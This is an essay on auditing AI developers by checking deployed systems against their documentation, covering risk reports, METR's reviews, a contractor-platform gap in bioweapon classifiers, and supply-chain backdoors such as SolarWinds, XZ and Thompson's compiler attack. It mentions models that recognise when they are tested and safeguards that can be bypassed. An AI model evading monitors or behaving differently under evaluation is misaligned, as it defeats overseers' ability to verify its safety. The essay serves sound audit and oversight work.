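# Auditing AI developers by inspecting deployed systems rather than their documentation

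## Documents and deployed artifacts as audit evidence

Companies that build large AI models publish documents describing what a model can do, which dangers the company tested for, and which safeguards it has against misuse. Customers, insurers and regulators mostly have to take these documents on trust. An outside auditor can give them a better basis for judgment, using two kinds of evidence. Documentation is whatever a developer writes about its systems. Deployed artifacts are the things that make up or record the running system, such as the model's files, its settings, the code that handles each request, and the logs. Auditing from deployed artifacts means examining the system that people actually use to check whether the developer's account of it is true.

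### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the common formats. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a structured note to accompany a trained model, listing the model's version, intended uses, test data, results and known limitations. Because the card covers only the model, it may contain little about the product built around it. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 essay from the AI Research Center, lists system prompts, routing logic, tool permissions and logging among the details that can be missing.

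A system card covers a model's safeguards and test results as well as the model itself. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 shows why that helps, because GPT-5 combined a fast model, a reasoning model, a router that chose between them in real time, and smaller fallback models. Even so, the main tests in the card covered only particular models in that system. Developers also use the label loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mostly describes the company's pre-release evaluations of one model.

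Risk reports are newer than system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's current policy and explains how the two formats differ. A system card comes out with each model, while a risk report is due every three to six months and covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, as well as safeguards and security controls. It ends with an overall rating for each category of catastrophic risk. The documents also refer to one another. For example, in a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" rather than "very low" and cited its August risk report for the reasons.

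The safety framework underlies these documents. It is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table that pairs capability thresholds with planned mitigations. One threshold concerns AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The planned mitigations include "classifier guards" (safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them) and access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from those guards. Frameworks change, and this one went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so an auditor has to establish which version applied on the day in question. The auditor also has to separate commitments from aims, because Anthropic describes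 some of its published safety goals as targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

### The parts of a deployed system

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses the word "substrate" for the technical components on which a system's behaviour depends, from the underlying model to the hosting environment. The useful division for an auditor is by what each component does and who can change it.

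| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as served | The numbers that training produced, in the copy that answers requests | The developer, though a customer or cloud company may host the copy |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text | The developer in its own apps; elsewhere, the business that builds on the model |
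| Safety classifiers | Screen inputs or outputs and can block them | The developer; a business may add its own |
| Routing | Decides which model or version handles a request | The developer, or a business that combines several models |
| Tool permissions | Set which searches, programs and files the model can use | Developer, business and user, each for their own part |
| Surrounding code | Carries requests between the other parts and applies the settings | Whoever runs the server in question |
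| Logs | Record requests, decisions and changes | Whoever runs the server in question |

The items in the right-hand column cause much of the practical difficulty. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) distinguishes the upstream companies that supply a model from the "system integrators" that build it into products, and notes that integrators may bear responsibility for failures in technology they hardly control. This division also limits what auditors can inspect. An auditor with the developer's full cooperation still cannot read the system prompt that a medical chatbot company keeps on its own servers, and an auditor of the chatbot company cannot inspect the developer's classifiers.

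Products built on the same weights can also behave quite differently. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 in areas where its safety classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, where they do. An auditor who tested the weights without the classifiers would therefore misjudge Fable 5 in the areas the classifiers cover.

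### Verification, evaluation and audit

People use "audit" for everything from a checklist to a months-long investigation. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the stated amount of computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, by a qualified party, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

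Evaluation includes measuring how often a model gives dangerous help with biology, while verification includes checking a developer's statement that a particular classifier screens the model's answers. A system can do well in evaluation and still fail verification, for example if the model refuses nearly every dangerous request in testing while the classifier described in the system card is switched off.

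Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also measure the company against outside standards and good practice, because verification alone is worth little if the company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". They also propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit justifies. What an auditor can check also depends on what the developer has kept. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) list documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions that outside scrutiny requires.

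### Abstraction error and configuration drift

An auditor can correctly assess what they examine and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this abstraction error, in which an auditor treats a partial or simplified unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

The auditor may examine the flagship product while the developer also runs riskier variants, such as preview builds for partners or internal tools with broader permissions. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window contributes to harm inside a program that chains many tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model low-risk. The auditor may also find the public interface well defended but overlook the servers that store the weights, which a thief could copy and run without the safeguards.

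Configuration drift, the remaining form, is change in a system's settings after someone has tested or described it. It bears most directly on inspecting deployed systems. If a developer enables a new tool, relaxes a filter's threshold, swaps in a different classifier or reroutes some users at certain hours, the earlier test results no longer describe the product, even if the weights are identical. An auditor can make a similar mistake without any change over time by testing a staging copy, a rehearsal version that engineers often keep separate from the one the public uses. The auditor can apply those results to the public version only after establishing that the settings match.

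*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) examines how to identify models that appear under code names before their official launch. The published limit on how much text one such model could take in at once was 1,048,576 tokens (word fragments) in the preview and 1,310,720 in production. A tester who compared the preview model with the later specification could have wrongly ruled out a match. The remedy was to recover the launch-time settings from archived web pages.

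Auditing practice has been slow to address these problems. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and others in which over 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 percent target the full system. Their own search, which ended in late 2024, gathered 4,259 records, of which 58 treated the integration of parts as central to an audit. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. In aerospace, by contrast, certification requires system-level tests for system-level faults. Testing only the finished application is not enough either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that such a test can miss components that activate only under certain conditions or cause trouble only in combination with particular others.

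### Artifact tracing

One way to guard against abstraction error is to tie each conclusion to a component that the auditor has examined in place. Artifact tracing does this in four steps:

1. Take a written claim from the developer's documentation, with its date and version.
2. Split it into sub-claims, each of which is either true or false of the running system.
3. For each sub-claim, find the component that should make it true.
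4. Compare that component, as deployed, with the claim.

A developer might claim that "every request to this model is screened for biological-weapons content". This implies that a classifier for such content exists and that it runs on every route by which a request can reach the model, which might include the company's app, the interface that other businesses' software uses, internal tools and contractors' platforms. It also implies that a positive result has some consequence, such as a block or an alert, and that no account is exempt. To check these claims, an auditor would look for the routing rules, the code path (the sequence of program steps that a request passes through), the setting that determines what happens after a positive result, and the list of exemptions. The auditor can't tell from a settings file how well the classifier recognises dangerous content, and has to measure that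 separately.

When auditors test a developer's claims against its deployed systems, the exact wording of those claims matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) makes its statement about classifiers only for the company's "generally released models", and Anthropic's safety framework openly provides for exemptions. An auditor who tested whether classifiers covered every Anthropic model without exception would find that the systems contradict a commitment the company never made.

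The last step can narrow a claim as well as pass or fail it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with models that can recognise when they are being tested, proposes a report that sets the original claim beside the narrower claim that the evidence supports and explains the difference. The same format suits a trace. For example, an auditor might narrow the screening claim to "requests through the public app and the business interface go through a biological-weapons classifier, except those from vetted accounts".

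A real gap of this kind became public in August 2026, when Anthropic released a risk report. According to The Next Web's article on it, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers, and about 50,000 people had access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later ran a model over the human side of the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that were not explained by its own teams' work or deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

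The company disclosed all this itself, and acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report. An outside auditor could have found the gap earlier by checking the screening claim for every route to the model, but only if they knew the contractor route existed. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, and they regard it as the core challenge of verification at high levels of assurance.

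### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Documents record intentions and reasons, which are mostly missing from artifacts. A settings file can show that a classifier is off for some group of accounts, but the auditor will need an approval record or an interview to learn whether a manager approved an exemption for vaccine researchers or an engineer forgot to turn the classifier back on. Documents also supply the claims that the auditor tests, since a blocking threshold of 0.8 is neither right nor wrong until someone has stated what the classifier is supposed to catch.

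Documents have familiar weaknesses as audit evidence. Their writers have a stake in the result, the text goes out of date, and readers apply a true statement about one configuration to all of them. An omission like the one in Anthropic's February report can make a document misleading even when nobody is dishonest.

Artifacts can mislead an auditor in ways that are harder to notice. The code may contain a safeguard that no request reaches. The settings may be correct on the day of the inspection and different a week later. A log may be empty because nothing happened or because nothing was writing to it. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, flagged traffic never reached any review mechanism, so an auditor who looked there for signs of trouble would have been reassured. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses the phrase "well-attested irrelevance" for the result of a flawless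 check of a trivial claim.

The case for inspecting deployed systems therefore has to be made claim by claim, since artifacts are not inherently more trustworthy than documents. For each claim, the case depends on what inspection would give an outsider reason to believe that documents alone could not, and on how much access it requires. Inspection is a good way to check which classifier runs on which traffic, for example, but minutes and emails are likely to be better evidence than anything on the servers of whether a company's leaders weighed the risks seriously before a release.

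## What an auditor can learn from documents alone

An auditor can read what a company has published at little expense and without anyone's permission. How much the auditor learns depends on how much developers disclose and whether their reasoning is sound. Two public indexes measure how much developers disclose, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has checked the reasoning in several of Anthropic's risk reports.

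### What documents are good for

A detailed risk report saves an auditor some work, because its writers have to break a general assurance into testable claims. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides its case about misalignment (roughly, models acting on goals their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. Claim 5, for example, is that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. It has separate sub-claims for use of the models by Anthropic and by customers, and an appendix describes how the company monitors internal use. An auditor checking Claim 5 against the running system therefore knows which monitors to ask about.

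The numbering also makes it easier to see how the argument fits together. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, in each of which it rates the possibility only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail together. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the four sub-claims at once. A reader can notice this problem without any access to the models. Companies also tend to describe the same test in several documents, so a reader can check them for contradictions.

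Outsiders can hold a company to a commitment it has published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared METR's findings on the pace of Anthropic's research with the company's safety framework. It looked to Cotra as though Anthropic had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders could make that comparison only because Anthropic had published the threshold.

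Documents can also tell auditors about things they would have had no reason to look for. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed the gap in biological-weapons screening on its contractor platforms. According to The Next Web, the company also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had volunteered, presuming that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the report cannot verify.

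### How complete the documents are

The broadest measure of disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scores 13 companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) against 100 indicators, each describing something a company could make public. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties and release, and its later use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to search and then reviewing every item by hand.

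The average score in the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in its three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but much of that rise came from a change in method that let companies disclose new information in reports written for the Index. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, which makes a direct comparison with 58 unreliable. Still, the scores of several companies that appeared in both years fell sharply, including those of Meta (down 29 points), Mistral (down 37) and OpenAI (down 14). Some companies also stopped publishing specific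 facts, which a change in scoring method cannot explain. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The gaps in disclosure matter more to an auditor than the average. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. They published many evaluation results, but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't easily tell whether a model scored high by solving the problems or because they were in its training data.

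The gaps are larger for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. An initial survey, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found ample information about what agents could do and much less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer systems in more depth, recording 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. A second annotator checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections, though only four of them gave substantive comments.

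The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (about 17 percent), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56 percent). Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations specific to them.

Staufer and colleagues drew these figures from public material and correspondence, and did not test how the agents behave. They wrote "None found" where they had found no information and "None" where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. An auditor should keep the same distinction, since an undocumented safeguard may still exist. The researchers also recorded only features of the agent itself, so an agent could have an empty safety entry even if the developer of its underlying model had published a long system card.

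Neither index measures accuracy. A company could earn a point on the Transparency Index with a disclosure that later turned out to be wrong. Checking whether a disclosure is accurate requires reading the document closely and asking the company questions about it, as METR has done with Anthropic.

### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, using redacted and unredacted drafts. The reviewers acknowledged that they had taken many of the company's answers on good faith and that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy.

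The most detailed published example of this kind of work is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. The worry is that an AI system able to do research by itself could speed up dangerous work, including the development of more capable AI. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

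METR objected to the survey on several grounds. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered estimates of both 1 percent and 45 percent, so it could not establish that the risk was "very low". METR also doubted that staff can judge this accurately, because its earlier experiments had shown that developers are poor at estimating the effect of AI on their work.

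It made smaller criticisms of the questionnaire's wording. The opening told employees that the questionnaire was a main input to ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Both could have nudged people towards lower estimates.

Anthropic summarized the survey results in its risk report by writing that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But it had also written in the Opus 4.6 system card that five respondents first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. An outsider could have noticed the tension by reading the two documents together, but METR learned only through correspondence that one of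 the five had never directly answered the question. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

Two further objections concerned Anthropic's reasoning and required no private information. Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that AI research would become dangerous to automate before fields such as biology or cybersecurity did. It had also treated the risk as low because AI research was not fully automated. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

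METR concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and people had used the deployed model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field.

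The review also shows how an outsider can get a document corrected. METR wrote one version of the review for the report as it stood on April 27 and another for the report with the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second version, METR dropped its complaint about the missing answer and a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. The larger objections remained because rewording the report could not make its coarse survey more precise. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", surveying more people, and publishing measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

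METR officially began the work on March 6 and delivered the two versions more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the section nor the review applied to it.

### METR's two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report under quite different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter any conclusions.

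Reviewers who see only the documents can check whether the numbered claims support one another and whether the safeguards would be adequate if they worked as described. They can't establish that a monitor runs on all the internal traffic it is supposed to cover.

The review of the section on automated research followed on November 5, as part of a much deeper investigation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR also had the private version of the August report.

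| Review | Section | What the reviewers worked from |
|---|---|---|
| METR, April 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report, private supplementary material, answers to questions, METR's own model tests |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report |
| METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) | Automated research, August report | The public and private versions of the report, internal data, staff interviews |

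The private version was less confident than the public one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up 1.97-fold by one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

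The difference matters because a twofold acceleration was also the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. METR agreed that the models covered by the report, those that existed on July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Someone who read only the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect this.

An auditor who checked Anthropic's sentence literally might have passed it, because 1.97 is less than 2 and the company's best private estimate was also below 2. But the sentence left out the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review with most of the key evidence redacted, shows how large that uncertainty can be. Brinsa reports that benchmark scores in METR's main analysis had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October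 2025 as before, and that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With measurements this rough, nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below 2.

### How much the deeper access explains

One team reviewed the August report using only its text, while another also had the data. The teams examined different sections making different kinds of claim, so a difference between their findings could come from either the subject or the access. METR's April review of the February report and its November review cover the same subject, but by August Anthropic had newer models and had revised its threshold for automated AI research.

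The November review by itself allows a fairer comparison, because METR could see the public wording, the private wording and the underlying data on a single question. The level of confidence differed between the public and private texts, and anyone with both could have found the discrepancy. METR's figure of 1.97 also came from the private text. An auditor would have learned a good deal from reading the longer document alone.

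The underlying data, which included scores for unreleased models, helped METR judge whether the acceleration was real. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a single jump at the Mythos model and no other change of pace, which, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could argue. An outsider could not have learned the scores from the published documents, although Anthropic could have included them.

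The case is therefore good evidence for giving auditors deeper access, but it supports artifact tracing only indirectly. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The investigation was originally going to include a check of how Anthropic allocated its computing power, which would have come closer to tracing. Anthropic removed that part midway, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR.

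The claim that research is going twice as fast was also hard to trace, because no setting or line of code makes it true. Tracing would have suited the misalignment section better, because Anthropic relied there on monitors, blocking classifiers and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), which an auditor can look for in a running system. But METR reviewed that section from the text alone.

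## Methods from software supply-chain audits and open-source security reviews

An auditor who reads the code behind a monitor or a classifier also needs to know that the deployed system runs that code. Software auditors have worked on the same problem for decades. Programmers write source code, and a build system uses a compiler to translate it into a binary, the form a computer can run. The supplier then packages and signs the binary, and customers download and run it. Someone can alter the program at any of these stages, so an auditor who finds no tampering at one stage still knows little about the next. Lamb and Zacchiroli point out in *Reproducible Builds* that trusting open-source code is not the same as trusting the executable, which usually comes from a third party.

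### Attacks that a source review would miss

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of network-management tools. According to Krebs on Security (2021), many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used it. Attackers entered the company's development environment in September 2019 and later inserted a backdoor into Orion's updates. The backdoor was discovered in December 2020.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers left on a build server. Every second, the tool checked whether the program that compiles Orion was running. If it was, the tool backed up one source file, put a malicious version in its place, waited for the build to finish and restored the original. It made the swap only if the original was the exact version the attackers expected, because a failed build might have led developers to investigate. Anyone who read the source code before or after the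 build would have found nothing wrong.

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux, exploited a difference between the public repository and the released package. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor in two parts. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it during a build was only in the release archives, which Linux distributors build from, so a reviewer who read only the repository could not have seen that line.

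The attacker also made the backdoor hard to reproduce by adding it to the program only during certain builds, such as those for Debian packages on 64-bit Intel-type machines. Freund found it by observing the installed software, where remote logins were using a lot of processor time. In one comparison, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

Both attackers left traces in some version of the source code, if only for a few minutes. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that an attacker can avoid even this. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack uses that fact:

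1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the computer's login program and makes it accept a password the attacker knows.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions again.
3. Build this altered compiler and install it as the official one.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

Every compiler that people later build from the clean source will still contain the attack. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level scrutiny can protect someone from untrusted code. A partial answer is to compile the compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and check that the output matches the official binary.

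### Hashes, signatures and reproducible builds

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. An auditor can compare hashes to establish that the file they reviewed is identical to the one a customer downloaded, but they can't tell from a hash whether the file is safe.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to the holder of a secret key, so a valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature is little help if the attacker gets in before the file is signed. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the SolarWinds attackers compromised the code-signing infrastructure as well as the build system. In the mailing-list discussion of Freund's report on the XZ case, Liguori (2024) pointed out that the malicious individual clearly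 had access to the signing key.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check the build itself. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The developer publishes the source and a record of the build environment, and others rebuild the program on their own machines and compare hashes. Programmers first have to remove accidental differences, such as timestamps and file paths that the compiler copies into its output.

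An auditor with access to Orion's source code could have caught the SolarWinds attack by rebuilding the program on a clean machine, because the result would have differed from the official binary. The same method would not have exposed the XZ backdoor to someone who started from the release archive, because a faithful rebuild would have included it. The method also fails if every rebuilder uses the same compromised compiler. A match shows that a binary came from a particular source with particular tools, but auditors still have to review the source and the tools themselves.

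In May 2026, Debian, a Linux distribution on which many others are based, announced that its software would block both new packages that outsiders cannot reproduce and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that the release team would consider exceptions.

Gevers also distinguished between two ways of testing. In a stress test, the Reproducible Builds project builds each package under deliberately varied conditions. It listed 95.2 percent of 37,469 source packages for Debian's next release as reproducible on one common type of processor. The other test recreates the binaries Debian ships, using the recorded build environment. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put its success rate at over 98 percent. Gevers acknowledged that some people call the second test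 "easy", but it is the one that checks the programs users run, which is why an auditor of a deployed system would want it.

### Build records and bills of materials

When an auditor can't rebuild a program, the next best evidence is its provenance, a verifiable record of what went into it, which process made it and who ran that process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades how hard this record is to fake. Its build levels are cumulative:

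| SLSA build level | What the supplier must do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provide a record of how the build system made the program | Anyone who handles the record can forge it |
| 2 | Use a hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Someone who controls a build may be able to interfere with the service |
| 3 | Isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach | An attacker who takes over the build service itself can sign false records |

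SLSA's build levels cover one stage of the supply chain, while in-toto, an open-source framework, can cover every stage. A project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier checks that authorized parties performed the steps and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

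An in-toto layout that required XZ's release archives to match the repository, apart from a list of declared exceptions, could have exposed the extra line. But an attacker who runs a project may also be able to write its layout. In-toto might have missed the SolarWinds attack because the source file was altered only during the build, so hashes taken at the start and end would have looked normal.

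*Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!* (Cascadian and Lamb, 2025) describes a software bill of materials as an inventory of the components in a piece of software. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. When the XZ backdoor was discovered in March 2024, a company with accurate inventories could quickly have found which of its products contained the affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Before then, the same inventories would have listed XZ as an ordinary component. An inventory is also a claim by the supplier, so an auditor has to compare it with the software to know whether it is complete.

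### The TrueCrypt audit

TrueCrypt was a popular free disk-encryption program whose developers were anonymous. In 2013, after news of the US National Security Agency's efforts to undermine encryption, the cryptographer Matthew Green called for a public audit of it.

On the blog Cryptography Engineering (2013), Green quoted an earlier analysis of unexplained bytes that the Windows version wrote into each encrypted volume. The analysts could tell from the source code that these bytes were not a hidden copy of the encryption key. They could not be sure of this for the Windows program that people downloaded, because its developers might have built it from different source code.

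The TrueCrypt audit project had three goals, according to NCC Group's *iSEC Completes TrueCrypt Audit*: settle the status of TrueCrypt's licence, produce repeatable builds, and analyse the code in public. The security company iSEC Partners took on only the analysis. In *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment*, Junestam and Guigo (2014) reviewed version 7.1a's Windows driver and the code that starts an encrypted computer. They left out the cryptography, the Linux and Mac versions, and hidden volumes (a feature for concealing one encrypted volume inside another).

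The TrueCrypt auditors found 11 issues, four of medium severity and none of high severity. They found no evidence of a backdoor in the parts they examined. In one medium-severity issue, TrueCrypt did too little computation when it turned a password into a key, which made passwords easier to guess. The auditors also criticised the code quality and the outdated build tools, which included a 1993 compiler needed to reproduce the Windows program.

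A second team reviewed the cryptography the next year. Balducci, Devlin and Ritter (2015), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review*, reported four issues, two of them of high severity. In the more serious one, TrueCrypt could fail to reach the system's random-number generator on some unusual Windows configurations and use weaker sources of randomness for its encryption keys without warning the user. None of the four issues completely defeated the encryption in common use. This team also left out hidden volumes, and it did not have time to read all the code. Green (2015) wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *Truecrypt report* that TrueCrypt seemed relatively well designed and that the auditors had found no evidence of deliberate backdoors.

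Neither team checked whether the official Windows program came from the published source. Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet, a researcher at Concordia University, had already done so independently. In an October 2013 announcement, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Worcel (2013), he reported rebuilding three major versions, including 7.1a, and matching them to the official binaries. *Challenges and Implications of Verifiable Builds for Security-Critical Open-Source Software* (de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, 2014) extends the work to 16 versions. It reports close matches rather than identical files and traces the remaining differences to the build process.

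The 2014 paper's conclusion that the official binaries are "indeed backdoor-free" is too strong. The original announcement was more careful, warning that the match did not make TrueCrypt safe and that it narrowed the search for backdoors to the source code only for someone who trusted the compiler. The source reviews were therefore still necessary, and the match made them relevant to the program people had installed. Junestam and Guigo had recorded the hash of the source archive they reviewed, so anyone repeating the comparison could confirm they were starting from the same code.

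### Signing and rebuilding AI models

Much of a deployed AI system is ordinary software, such as routing code or the program that calls a safety classifier. A developer can make builds of this software reproducible, so that an auditor with access to the source can rebuild it and compare hashes. A developer can also hash and sign model weights, but it is difficult to connect the weights to the training that produced them.

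The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released software for signing models in April 2025 and a standard format in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool hashes every file in a model's package, lists the hashes and signs the list. The package can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights. If anyone changes a file afterwards, verification fails.

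A signature can't establish that a model package contains what the developer meant to train. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, note that public model hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended. They recommend signing the model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads, deploys or builds on it.

Some companies have started signing their models. NVIDIA signs those in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). But Liu and Tsai also found that the signature often covers a different file from the one people use. Many people who run models on their own computers choose a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and is usually made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the new file, but the signature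 only identifies who made it and does not show that they made it faithfully from the original weights.

Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could check this step by repeating it. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model hub Hugging Face that hold models in GGUF, a common format for quantized files. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment fully enough for an outsider to recreate the file from the recorded inputs alone. In up to 148 of them, a full record of the build environment was the only thing missing.

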